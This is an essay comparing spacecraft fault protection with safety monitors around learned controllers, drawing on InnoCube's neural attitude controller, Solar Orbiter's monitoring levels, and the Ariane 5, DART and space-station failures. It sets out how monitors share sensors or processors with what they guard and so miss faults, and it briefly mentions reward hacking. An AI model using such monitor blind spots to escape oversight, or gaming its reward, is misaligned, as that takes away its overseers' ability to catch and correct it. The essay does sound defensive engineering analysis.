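# Spacecraft fault protection as a model for safety monitors around learned controllers

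## What is being compared, and why?

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the set of on-board functions that detect, locate and respond to faults in a spacecraft. NASA engineers usually call it fault protection or fault management. Spacecraft need these functions on board because they spend long periods out of contact with the ground and repair crews can almost never reach them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) applied the practice to Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini. According to its *Fault Protection* (1995), the main purpose of such a system outside critical events is to put the craft into a safe state in which it can still receive commands.

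Engineers now propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a rule-based check or a small anomaly-detection model runs beside a learned controller and can take control away from it. Engineers have confidence in spacecraft fault protection, and whether the AI proposal deserves the same confidence depends on how closely the two cases match.

### A satellite that spins too fast

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities launched in January 2025. It turns using three small flywheels called reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up one of them, the satellite turns the other way. Once a second, an attitude controller compares the satellite's orientation, or attitude, with the one its operators want, and commands a torque from each wheel. On 30 October 2025 the operators gave this job to a neural network. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as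 the first success of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The network's main sensor was a gyroscope, which measures how fast the satellite rotates. Software added up the gyroscope's readings to estimate the attitude.

Suppose the network keeps commanding full torque about the satellite's long axis. The wheel torque and moment of inertia that Djebko and colleagues give imply that the rotation speeds up by about 11.6 degrees per second every second. The satellite would pass 20 degrees per second in under two seconds, or in about six with the cap that the operators set on the torque. Faster rotation strains the flexible antenna rods, degrades the radio link and makes the solar panels less effective. No operator could react in time. A pass over the ground station lasted about twelve minutes at most, and later experiments ran unsupervised.

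InnoCube protects against this with a monitor, a component that checks another component's behaviour or its effects and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. The monitor is part of what the team calls the Safety Cage, after an architecture that European space engineers recommend for learned models in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The monitor runs in parallel with the control loop and compares the telemetry with a short list of limits. If the rotation about any axis exceeds 20 degrees per second, the software immediately disables the controller and enters an idle state in which it sends no commands to the wheels. The operators must then reset the system themselves.

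Larger spacecraft have a fuller version of the idle state, called safe mode. In this minimal state, a spacecraft keeps its power, temperature and communication within bounds and waits for instructions from the ground. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) sets two conditions on safe mode. The fault that triggered it should not also compromise it, and it should use the minimum hardware that can hold a safe attitude. The rules justify the second condition on the grounds that complexity makes the mode less robust, since a mode that uses more parts is more likely to depend on one that has already failed.

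InnoCube needs less in safe mode because it has solar panels on each long side and gathers more power than it uses even while tumbling. A spacecraft that must face the Sun to survive needs a working controller in safe mode too. During an orbit insertion, the on-board system usually has to keep operating through a fault, as NASA (2012) notes in its draft *Fault Management Handbook*. Switching to safe mode therefore works only when there is a safe state to go to and time to reach it.

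### Faults, failures and the errors of a monitor

NASA defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault as a physical or logical cause of that failure. The spin is a failure, and the fault behind it might be a broken gyroscope, a software bug, a corrupted network file or a gap in the network's training.

Spacecraft monitors are appealing largely because they check for dangerous conditions rather than for particular faults. Nobody can list every fault, but the list of conditions that would destroy a small satellite is fairly short: loss of attitude, loss of power and a few others. NASA therefore tells designers to show that safing, the move into safe mode, will protect the vehicle from such conditions "regardless of the cause", even when nobody can think of a fault that would produce them. It also asks for a "safety net" of requirements, which designers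 derive mainly from the functions the mission must preserve. For example, a limit of 20 degrees per second on a satellite's spin applies whatever caused the spin.

A system can fail without a broken part. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell say that a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. InnoCube's first network came close to the second kind of failure. Its designers had trained it with no limit on rotation rate, and operators tightened the safety limits only after the satellite was in orbit. Djebko and colleagues recognised that the network might exceed 20 degrees per second on a long turn by doing what its training had rewarded. They retrained it with a penalty on rotation faster than 10 degrees per second, to leave a buffer below the limit.

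A monitor can raise a false alarm, reporting a fault that does not exist, or it can miss a real fault. On 15 December 2025 the measured speed of one of InnoCube's wheels jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's attitude stayed undisturbed. The jump was a measurement artefact, but a monitor with a tight limit on wheel speed could have shut down a healthy controller because of it. Looser limits avoid such false alarms but miss more real faults or detect them later, and a correct alarm can be useless if it comes too late. NASA acknowledges in its rules for crewed spacecraft that designers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is not always possible afterwards.

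Redundancy, the duplication of functions or mechanisms, is the usual defence against a part that breaks. InnoCube, for example, carries a spare attitude-control board, which stays off until the operators need it. A common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail for one shared reason, defeats this redundancy. Examples from Goddard Space Flight Center include wires of the main and spare units that short against each other, and a failure that blocks the switch to the spare.

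A controller and its monitor can fail this way too. If InnoCube's gyroscope stuck at zero in the middle of a turn, the estimated attitude would stop changing. The controller would keep commanding torque to finish the turn, and the satellite would spin faster and faster. The monitor would not detect the spin because it gets the rotation rate from the same gyroscope.

### Controllers that come from training

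InnoCube's original controller is a formula that adds a torque proportional to the attitude error to one proportional to the rotation rate, using constants that engineers tuned by hand. Anyone can read the formula and work out what the controller will do. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. The InnoCube network takes in 39 numbers, including the current and previous attitude errors, rotation rates and wheel speeds. It passes them through three layers of 64 simple computing units each and outputs three torque commands.

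Reinforcement learning produced those layers by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the network outputs torque commands, the simulator computes how the satellite would move, and a reward function scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For InnoCube the score was highest when the satellite pointed within about one degree of its target and had nearly stopped rotating. The designers also penalized jerky commands to prevent reward hacking, in which a network scores well without doing the intended job. The last round of training ran for a billion steps of one simulated second each, or roughly 32 years of flight. Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite from run to run, for instance changing its moments of inertia by up to 15 percent, so that the network would tolerate errors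 in the model.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains from the test engineers' perspective why learned controllers are hard to verify before flight. Traditional spacecraft verification concentrates on whether code runs correctly on the flight hardware, but a neural network can run correctly and still choose bad actions. Exhaustive testing is impossible because, with 39 inputs, a grid of only ten values for each would have 10^39 points. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover whole ranges of inputs at once, so far works only for small state spaces and short time horizons. Realistic tests are also slow. Before flying their own learned controller on a small satellite, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, but only ten with the flight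 processor in the loop and eight with attitude-control hardware.

The simulator is also never quite right. InnoCube's wheels ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds after power-on, each for a different, random time, and sometimes did not respond near zero speed. The simulation included neither effect, but the network coped with both. On its first flight, it settled within one degree of the target on all three axes after 114 seconds. This is good evidence that the network can handle those two effects, but much weaker evidence that it can handle others, because neural networks tend to do well between the cases in their training data and badly on inputs unlike them, which engineers call out-of-distribution. Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting deadlock a "trust gap", in which operators will not fly a system that has had too little testing, and the system cannot get the testing it needs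 without flying.

### The analogy as an argument

The case for putting a monitor around a learned controller often rests on the spacecraft precedent. Written out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Spacecraft survive faults that nobody predicted.
2. They survive because a separate, simpler component watches the working functions and can take over from them.
3. A learned controller may also fail in ways that nobody predicts.
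4. So a learned controller should have a separate, simpler component that watches it and can take over.

The third step is the easiest to grant, given how little anyone can verify before flight. The weight falls on two premises about separateness.

One premise of the argument is that spacecraft monitors are separate from what they watch. The NASA and Goddard documents do not establish this, because they contain design rules, which are weak evidence about the hardware that flew. If spacecraft monitors have often shared sensors, computers or assumptions with the functions they guard, then either separation matters less than claimed or spacecraft are a weaker precedent than commonly thought.

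The other premise is that a monitor around a learned controller can be separate in the same sense. This looks plausible for a fixed rule like InnoCube's rotation limit, at least for the rule itself. But a fixed rule needs a measurable quantity and a number to compare it with, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers cannot always put a constraint in mathematical form. This is one reason to use a learned monitor, whose decision rule engineers fit to data. The one they tested on their own satellite is a statistical model that uses activity inside the neural network to predict whether the controller is about to miss its requirements. Such a monitor can detect trouble that no fixed rule covers. But like the controller, it is a product of training data and a simulator, so the premise is much less secure here.

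### Three meanings of "independent"

Engineers describe monitors as independent in at least three senses, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

Two components are physically separate if they share no hardware, such as a processor, a power supply, wiring or sensors. InnoCube's monitoring module is not physically separate from the control loop, because it is part of the same attitude-control software and reads the same telemetry. This is why the stuck gyroscope could mislead both. Djebko and colleagues write that the module runs independently of the control loop, which is fair as a description of the software. The limits on wheel speed offer some protection because they do not depend on the gyroscope. With the wheel on the long axis held to 700 revolutions per minute, a satellite that starts at rest can spin at no more than about 24 degrees per second, so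 the spin would exceed its own limit only slightly, though undetected.

Components are separately designed if different people, methods or principles produced them. In its requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA distinguishes similar redundancy, such as two identical computers, from dissimilar redundancy, such as a computer backed by a simple mechanical device. The distinction is especially important for neural networks because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. A second copy on a second processor would protect against a dead chip but would repeat every bad decision. InnoCube's Safety Cage does well by this standard because its limits came from an engineering analysis of how the satellite could come to harm, while the network's behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

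A controller and its monitor fail independently, in the statistical sense, if learning that the controller has failed does not change the probability that the monitor fails at the same moment. An engineer can then multiply their two small failure probabilities to get the far smaller probability that both fail at once. Physical separation and separate design each make independence more likely by removing some shared causes of failure. Neither guarantees it, because two teams who never meet can build different devices from the same mistaken specification.

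InnoCube's original, formula-based controller is a less contrived case. It is the obvious candidate for a backup if operators wanted the satellite to keep pointing after the network was shut off. Djebko and colleagues stress that its developers built it before the network and independently of it, but also mention that those developers tuned its constants in a similar simulation setup. If that simulation misrepresents the satellite in some way that matters, both controllers may have the same flaw despite their separate designs.

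## How does a spacecraft keep its monitors separate from what they watch?

Solar Orbiter, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe launched in February 2020, cannot tumble and wait for help as InnoCube can. At its closest approach to the Sun, 0.28 times Earth's distance, sunlight is about 13 times as strong as at Earth, and the craft survives behind a flat heat shield that must face the Sun. After any failure near that point, the shield may point at most 6.5 degrees away from the Sun, and may stay more than 2.3 degrees off for no longer than 50 seconds. A radio signal from the craft takes about six minutes to reach Earth even when they are nearest each other, so the craft must recover on its own.

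### Five levels of monitoring

Solar Orbiter's designers arranged its monitors in five levels, shown in the table *FDIR hierarchy* (*Astronomy & Astrophysics*, 2021). The craft deals with each fault at the lowest level that can handle it and escalates only if that fails.

Level 1 checks run inside a single unit, such as a science instrument or the drive electronics of a reaction wheel. The unit tests its own hardware and software and tries to recover without the main computer. It has no authority over anything else. The checks share circuits, and often a processor, with what they check, so a unit that loses power cannot report the loss.

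At level 2, the central software checks readings from units and subsystems against limits, and it can reconfigure a unit or switch to a spare. This software runs on the main computer and also handles attitude control, heating, power and communications. It keeps a health record for each unit so that it does not switch back to one that has already failed. It runs on a separate processor from the units but gets many of its readings from them, so a unit that sends plausible but wrong numbers can mislead it.

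A typical check of this sort is a threshold with a persistence count. The software raises an alarm only if a reading exceeds the limit several times in a row, often three. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) recommends such filters against sensor noise and bits flipped by radiation. If noise pushes one reading in a thousand over the limit, and the errors are independent, three consecutive readings exceed it by chance about once in a billion. The count doesn't protect against a stuck sensor, which gives the same wrong reading every time. It also delays the alarm. On InnoCube, requiring three readings taken one second apart would add two seconds, during which full torque would speed up a spin by another 23 degrees per second.

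Level 3 handles faults that the central software cannot fix by swapping a unit. The software sends an alarm to the reconfiguration module, a piece of programmable hardware on separate circuit boards from the main processor. Depending on the alarm, the module either reboots the processor or switches to a spare one. These recoveries put the craft into survival mode, in which it discards its schedule of activities, turns off everything inessential and holds its shield toward the Sun. Once its star trackers and wheels work again, the craft moves by itself to what its designers call safe mode, in which it has full control of its attitude. Level 3 detects faults with the same software and processor as level 2, and only its response runs on separate hardware.

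At level 4, software plays no part in detection either. Hardware generates the alarm, and the reconfiguration module responds by switching to the spare processor and survival mode. The alarm is a hardwired electrical signal, so it reaches the module whether or not any program is running. JPL describes a similar arrangement for power, in which a circuit detects that the supply has stayed below a set value for a set time, disconnects all nonessential equipment, and only then signals the command computer.

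The best-known hardware alarm comes from a watchdog timer. The timer counts down, and healthy software restarts it before it reaches zero. If the software crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out and triggers a reset or a switch to the spare. This works for almost any cause of a crash and requires no information about the software's purpose. For the same reason, the timer cannot detect a program that computes the wrong torque but still restarts it on time.

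At level 5, operators on the ground watch the telemetry, work out what went wrong and follow recovery procedures. They can do far more than any on-board monitor, including uploading new software, but they see only what the craft measures and transmits. Their response is also slow. NASA lists the delays that designers must add up, including the wait for the next radio contact, the signal's travel time in both directions, and the time people need to understand the problem, agree on a plan and approve the commands.

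Operators cannot help a spacecraft that no longer receives their commands. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from the ground. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a fault on board and tries another receiver or antenna. The time limit has to be longer than any planned silence. Solar Orbiter, for example, must be able to go 76 days without contact. If it cannot restore its link after a serious fault, it turns slowly about the line to the Sun, so that one antenna's beam sweeps past Earth roughly every two and a half hours.

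### One runaway wheel

Suppose the drive electronics of one of Solar Orbiter's four reaction wheels fail and run the motor at full torque, whatever the main computer commands. This is an invented fault in a real design. The wheel keeps spinning faster, and the craft starts to turn in the opposite direction.

The drive electronics may have their own speed check that cuts the motor. If the same failure has disabled that check, the central software can still detect that the wheel has exceeded its speed limit for several readings. It then turns the wheel off and records it as failed. Three wheels are enough for full control, so the mission continues.

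Now suppose the speed reading has also frozen at a normal value. No limit on wheel speed will trip, and the shield begins to drift away from the Sun. The central software contains hard-coded monitors for this drift. When one of them trips, the software stops using the wheels and steers with thrusters, guided by Sun sensors and gyroscopes. It delays the reboot until after this change because the computer cannot steer while it restarts. Once the shield faces the Sun again, the craft checks the wheels before relying on them.

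If the central software has hung, none of this happens. The spare processor then has to take over through a hardware alarm, start up, and find the Sun within the same 50-second limit. Operators on the ground learn of the event minutes later at best, and they have to find the cause and decide whether to use the wheel again.

Different monitors are useful if the wheel is healthy but an error in the control software commands it to spin too fast. A check that compares the measured speed with the commanded speed will miss the error because the two match. A fixed speed limit or a monitor on the direction of the Sun may still catch it, because neither uses the command as its reference. The spare processor does not help much by itself, since it runs the same central software. The protection comes mostly from survival mode, which uses a simpler control method with thrusters instead of wheels.

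Even that method is not completely separate. Solar Orbiter works out its attitude from star trackers and gyroscopes in normal flight, and from Sun sensors and gyroscopes in survival mode. Because both modes use gyroscopes, the designers included extra ones. The main measurement unit has four, all running at once, and a second, more limited unit has four more.

### What each level shares with the controller

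The table below shows how separate the monitors are from the attitude controller in the central software, because that is the part a neural network would replace. The entries on hardware and authority follow Solar Orbiter's design, and those on design teams describe common practice.

| Level | Processor and power | Software | Sensor data | Authority to act | Design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
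| 1. Checks inside a unit | Own electronics, common power supply | Separate | Own internal readings, some of which the controller also uses | Own unit only | Often the unit's supplier |
| 2. Central-software checks | Shared | Same program, different routines | Largely shared | Resets units and selects spares, through the shared computer | Overlapping |
| 3. Software alarms | Shared for detection, separate boards for the response | Same program for detection | Largely shared | Reconfiguration module reboots or replaces the processor | Overlapping |
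| 4. Hardware alarms | Separate boards within the same on-board computer | Needs none of the central software | Electrical and timing signals | Reconfiguration module replaces the processor | Largely computer hardware engineers |
| 5. Ground | Separate | Separate | Shared, through telemetry | Separate, but only through the craft's radio | Operators, with the designers' advice |

Most of the monitors that check the spacecraft's overall behavior run on the computer they help to protect. Only the hardware alarms and ground controllers can both detect a fault in that computer and act on it from outside. The hardware alarms respond quickly but give little information about whether the craft is pointing the right way. Ground controllers can judge the pointing, but usually too late. InnoCube's Safety Cage shares a processor, a program and a gyroscope with the neural network, which is fairly ordinary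 spacecraft engineering by this standard. However, it lacks a set of levels above it like Solar Orbiter's.

The central software is itself divided, though. Solar Orbiter's designers split attitude control into a core, which runs the control algorithms, and a wrapper, which manages the equipment. The core cannot change its own mode. Only the wrapper or the ground can order a change, and most of the automatic orders come from a system-level function above both. This keeps the authority to change modes outside the control algorithms without requiring separate hardware, and engineers could do the same for a learned controller with little effort.

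Monitors can also depend on the software they watch. A monitor that makes sense in one mode can raise false alarms in another, so the central software sets and clears flags that determine when each monitor applies. An error in that software could therefore leave a monitor switched off when the spacecraft needs it.

### Fault containment regions

Engineers use fault containment regions to judge more exactly whether two parts are physically separate. A fault containment region is a part of a system built so that faults cannot spread into or out of it. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) sets out how NASA expects designers of crewed spacecraft to use the idea. Designers identify the regions by looking for shared hardware, such as a power supply, a clock signal or the circuit board that connects several cards. Parts that share such a resource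 belong to one region, and designers must assume that they can all fail together.

If a spacecraft must survive *f* failures, Hodson and colleagues require designers to spread functions over at least *f* + 1 regions when losing all of those functions together would be catastrophic. A controller and a monitor on the same processor count as one region, however carefully programmers have separated their code. To survive that processor's failure, the craft needs a protective function in another region. On Solar Orbiter, the reconfiguration module and the spare processor provide this protection.

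A region stops a short circuit from spreading, but wrong data can still cross its boundary. Designers usually do not treat a data link as a shared resource if it is properly electrically isolated, so they must also state which errors can cross the boundary and how the receiver handles them. In one example from Hodson and colleagues, a lander has three laser altimeters, each connected to its own interface unit. Three flight computers exchange the readings so that all three have the same set, then use the middle value. If one altimeter is wrong, the middle value either comes from a healthy altimeter or lies between two healthy readings. The method fails if two altimeters are wrong in the same direction.

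Separate regions can also fail together for reasons that a wiring diagram does not show. The common causes listed in the paper include the same software or compiler in several regions, the same hardware design or calibration process, a shared physical space that one fire could fill, and a shared outside supply. In practice, according to the paper, it is not unusual for some of these to remain, and how many a programme accepts depends on its tolerance for risk. The paper is stricter about emergency systems such as launch abort, which designers may not count toward the required number of survivable failures. The main system must meet that requirement without them.

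### Time, false alarms and harm

A monitor must also act in time. NASA asks designers to estimate the time to criticality, which is the time from the start of a failure to the point where it has irrevocably compromised a mission goal. A probe that leaks propellant on its way to a planet, for example, reaches that point when too little remains for the work in orbit, even if nobody would notice the shortage for years. Designers then add up the delays in sensing, transmission, persistence counting, decision and response, and compare the total with the time available.

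A small fault can be more dangerous than a large one. The handbook notes that a severe leak is easy to detect, while a small one may drain a lot of propellant before it crosses a threshold. Tests that use only severe faults would miss this danger.

The time available also determines who should respond. JPL puts a response on board only when the ground cannot practically provide it or when the craft needs it within two weeks of detecting the failure. Operators handle everything else. Where possible, on-board responses should run in order of increasing severity. For example, a craft might first restart a unit, then replace it, and only then abandon its work for safe mode.

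More severe responses need stronger evidence. If a false reading could make a spacecraft cut its radio link or switch hardware irreversibly, JPL calls for two simultaneous, independent detections. It prefers direct measurements to calculated ones. It also requires that a false alarm be harmless in itself, but during critical events such as an orbit insertion, this is only a goal.

Hodson and colleagues explain that designers setting a threshold have to lean either toward identifying every failed component or toward never flagging a healthy one as failed. Leaning toward the first can make a system switch off good parts until it has no spares left, while leaning toward the second can leave a faulty part in control. NASA suggests that designers set a limit by asking what would happen at worst if it were two or three times as large, and then if it were half or a tenth as large.

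NASA's draft also lists "do no harm" among its categories of requirements. A protective mechanism must improve reliability without creating a condition worse than the one it treats. This is hard because each monitor and each switch to a spare can itself fail, and engineers can end up adding mechanisms to protect the protective mechanisms. Solar Orbiter has a last-chance configuration for when its monitors keep triggering, whether or not the faults are real. The spacecraft switches to a minimal set of equipment, mostly spare units, and ignores nearly all its saved settings in case one of them is the cause. It also disables its own fault responses so that they don't disturb this state, then points at the Sun and waits.

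### Faults that the monitors do not have to cover

Spacecraft fault protection has a narrower job than a monitor around a neural network would have. To keep fault protection simple, JPL does not usually require it to guard against design errors in the spacecraft's hardware or software, although some responses, such as those to overheating, help against them anyway. JPL also lets designers assume that each fault occurs only after the response to the previous one has ended. Similarly, Solar Orbiter's system does not have to handle consecutive failures in one chain of equipment, or failures in different places at nearly the same time.

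NASA takes a broader view in its 2012 draft handbook, but not a consistent one. One sample requirement exempts a design error that causes several hardware faults at once. Elsewhere the handbook warns against concentrating on parts that break at random, because human faults account for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the system failures in databases of past failures. The safety net is meant to handle causes that nobody predicted, but the handbook says the net may respond to them too slowly.

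When a neural network turns a satellite the wrong way, the failure resembles a design error far more than a worn-out bearing. The spacecraft monitors that check outcomes, such as the direction of the Sun, are therefore a better precedent for the AI proposal than the larger system for detecting and replacing broken units.

### The price of separation

A separate monitor needs its own electronics, and perhaps its own sensors and power supply, all of which add mass and cost. It also needs testing, and NASA estimates that fully checking fault management takes hundreds or even thousands of tests, many of which require engineers to inject faults. For its cheapest and most risk-tolerant class of missions, NASA accepts a single set of equipment with minimal fault tolerance, and InnoCube is in roughly this position.

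Separation can also make a system less available. In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same calculation and send a result only if they agree. This makes a wrong output much less likely, but the failure of either processor now stops output from both. Hodson and colleagues use this example to show that a technique that makes outputs more trustworthy often makes them less likely to arrive.

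These drawbacks favour simple monitors. A circuit that compares a voltage with a fixed number has few ways to fail, and engineers can test most of them. A simple monitor can also run on hardware far too small for the controller, which makes physical separation cheaper. But it tends to detect only crude faults. Spacecraft designers partly address this by placing simple checks on the few quantities that matter most and leaving subtler diagnosis to software or people.

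Robert Rasmussen, an engineer at JPL, made a different argument against a separate protective layer. In *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals* (2008), he argued that fault protection belongs inside the design of the control system. One good practical reason to agree is that a monitor needs some model of what the controller is meant to be doing to distinguish a fault from a deliberate action. A planned fast turn, for example, can look just like a runaway wheel. If one team designs the controller and another adds the monitor later, the two may work from different models of the spacecraft, and the monitor may interfere with a healthy controller or fail to flag a faulty one. NASA similarly asks for fault management that is "dyed in" and not "painted on". It also observed that projects with a separate fault-management team gave the subject more attention but risked isolating it from the rest of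 the engineering.

Rasmussen's argument is compatible with separate hardware, since engineers can design a controller and its monitor together and still run them on different processors. But a joint team is more likely than separate teams to build the same mistaken assumption into both. Independent review can partly remedy this. Hodson and colleagues report that analyses of how components fail work best when independent assessors carry them out, although these assessors often sit with the design team because they need to understand the system in detail.

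ESA has moved toward joint design. The *SAVOIR FDIR handbook* (Radu, Girouart and Rosa, 2024) is a non-binding guide that ESA and European industry wrote together, and its third issue came out in June 2024. It gives each project an FDIR architect, who works closely with the system engineer from the early requirements onward and must show that each protective measure is worth its added complexity. Small or educational missions may skip or merge some of the steps.

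The same revision describes a design that separates detection from action to gain speed. The Earth Return Orbiter, ESA's craft for bringing Martian samples home, would have to approach and capture a small container in orbit around Mars. Its first computer detects a failure, but the designers prefer to have a second computer carry out the collision-avoidance manoeuvre because it can react faster in some situations. As on Solar Orbiter's third level, a fault that stops the first computer from detecting the failure could still prevent the alarm.

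The handbook has no guidance yet on monitors that use AI. *SAVOIR FDIR Handbook update* (Fontana, Girouart and colleagues, 2023) described a feasibility study, Detect-AI, which compared algorithms for predicting failures and found no literature on their use in orbit. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) still listed AI-based FDIR as an open topic, because ongoing projects had not provided enough information for the handbook. The working group put what it had gathered into a technical note for the next update.

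## When have spacecraft monitors shared the fault they were meant to catch?

Design rules and diagrams show how engineers intend to separate a vehicle's parts, but what those parts share often becomes clear only when something breaks. The most detailed evidence comes from inquiries into losses and near-losses. In four cases, involving a launcher, a small rendezvous craft, a space station and an astronomy satellite, a fault got past protection that looked separate from it.

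### Ariane 5: two units running one program

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Its main computer steered using orientation and speed data from an inertial reference unit, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, identical in hardware and software. One was active while the other ran alongside it as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if it detected that the active unit had failed.

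According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run on into the flight so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the programme kept the software the same, so the routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

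The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and at 36.7 seconds the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit's processor detected the error and shut down, as its specification required, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the direction of the airflow and broke up.

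The error check inside each unit correctly detected that a number was too large, but the response was the problem. Engineers had specified a shutdown with random hardware failures in mind, so that a healthy twin could take over from a broken unit. Here neither unit had broken, and both were running the same program on the same rocket. The board concluded that the rule had switched off two healthy units.

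Ariane 5 carried two units to protect the flight against a broken part, but both relied on the same assumption about how large one value could get. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent and partly because they believed those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

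Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that giving each copy of a program its own sensors helps only a little, because the sensors measure much the same situation. On Ariane 5, the two units failed a twentieth of a second apart. Such failures can also occur in software with a long service record. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, although the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event. The pilots used manual braking to stop the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

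Another alarm would not have saved Ariane 5, because the rocket needed another source of attitude data. A plausibility check in the main computer might have rejected the diagnostic pattern, but the computer would then have had no attitude data to steer with, since an inertial unit that has shut down cannot recalculate its attitude in flight. A unit with different software might have provided the data, although experiments have shown that even independently written programs share some faults.

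The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board did not specifically ask for such a unit. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. It also recommended that engineers confine a software error to the task where it occurs, devise backups where feasible, and consider software failures when deciding which components are critical. Finally, it asked for complete tests with as much real equipment as possible. Software models had replaced the inertial units in the programme's full flight simulations, and the board thought that including the real units could have exposed the error.

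One protective system on the rocket, the self-destruct mechanism, did work. It triggered when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, which it could detect without information from the inertial units.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong because searchers recovered both units, investigators read the error from the units' memories, and simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

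### DART: a collision alarm with the wrong position

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. It was to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for much of a 24-hour mission. To keep the demonstration fully autonomous, its designers gave the spacecraft no means of receiving commands.

DART's navigation software continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver. This reset was a simple form of fault recovery, but it made the problem worse. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The software reset about every three minutes, long enough for an uncorrected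 velocity error of that size to produce a position error of more than 100 metres.

The readings should still have brought the estimates closer to the true values. But a late change to the gain, which sets how much weight the software gives to measurements, had made the software rely too heavily on its own estimates. The team had not tested the change properly because of schedule pressure. When investigators later analysed pre-flight test data with the original setting, the cycle of resets stopped.

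DART came near its target, MUBLCOM, but wasted fuel on constant corrections. Operators noticed the navigation problem and the fuel use but could do nothing about either. At close range, an optical sensor began to measure the direction of MUBLCOM accurately. The sensor would also measure distance only after DART passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so it could steer straight at MUBLCOM but could not determine its distance from the satellite.

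DART's collision-avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the spacecraft hit MUBLCOM. The system had its own logic but took its position and speed from the same navigation data as the guidance system. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but the navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. DART began its retirement manoeuvre 3 minutes and 49 seconds after the collision because it had calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, though about 30 percent remained. MUBLCOM survived in a slightly higher orbit.

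Lack of time was probably not the main problem. If DART had been closing at 1.5 metres per second throughout, it was still about 125 metres from its target when the system activated. A separate rangefinder would have shown the distance shrinking. The optical sensor could also have measured the distance, but the software switched that function on only after a manoeuvre that required good navigation.

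The board recommended that future rendezvous craft have collision-avoidance sensing "completely independent of the spacecraft's primary navigation sensors". Even DART's optical sensor would not meet that standard, because it was also the main sensor for close-range navigation.

DART's pre-flight tests had a similar weakness. Most of the team did not know that the reset used the GPS velocity, so nobody corrected the receiver's velocity error or included it in the simulation, where the receiver measured velocity perfectly. The fault analysis also concentrated on navigation components that stopped working altogether, and neglected those that kept working, but badly. Hodson and colleagues warned in 2024 that designers may still analyse only benign failures, such as a loss of function.

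### The space station: one wire to three computers

In 2007 two computer systems, one for command and one for guidance, controlled the Russian segment of the International Space Station. Each had three redundant computers, or lanes, and needed only one to run, according to *Tense Day Ends in Some Relief for Space Station*. On 13 June, while the shuttle Atlantis was docked, all six computers lost power. The autopilot could no longer fire thrusters to hold the station steady for the shuttle's departure, and atmosphere control stopped working.

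Russian officials suspected the electricity from a solar array that the shuttle crew had just installed. Engineers disconnected the array, but the computers behaved much as before, Spaceflight Now reported. They next suspected a device that monitored the power supply, and the cosmonauts bypassed it with jumper cables. By the evening of 15 June, two lanes of each system were running again, according to NASASpaceflight's *Teamwork, Expertise and Confidence* (2007).

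It took weeks longer to find out why this had worked. James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, obtained NASA's internal report and described its findings in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). The monitor protected the computers from power surges too large for the ordinary filters. When it detected one, it turned the computers off through a command line connected to all three redundant units. Water had condensed on the connectors, probably because of a faulty dehumidifier nearby, and corroded them. A short circuit in the line then acted as an "off" command, though there had been no surge.

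The designers had provided three computers so that the station could keep operating if two failed. But a single short could disable all three, so they belonged to one fault containment region. An analysis limited to loss of function would have missed this, because a monitor that stops working only leaves the computers unprotected from surges, which matters only when a surge comes. The danger was that the monitor could issue its command when nothing was wrong.

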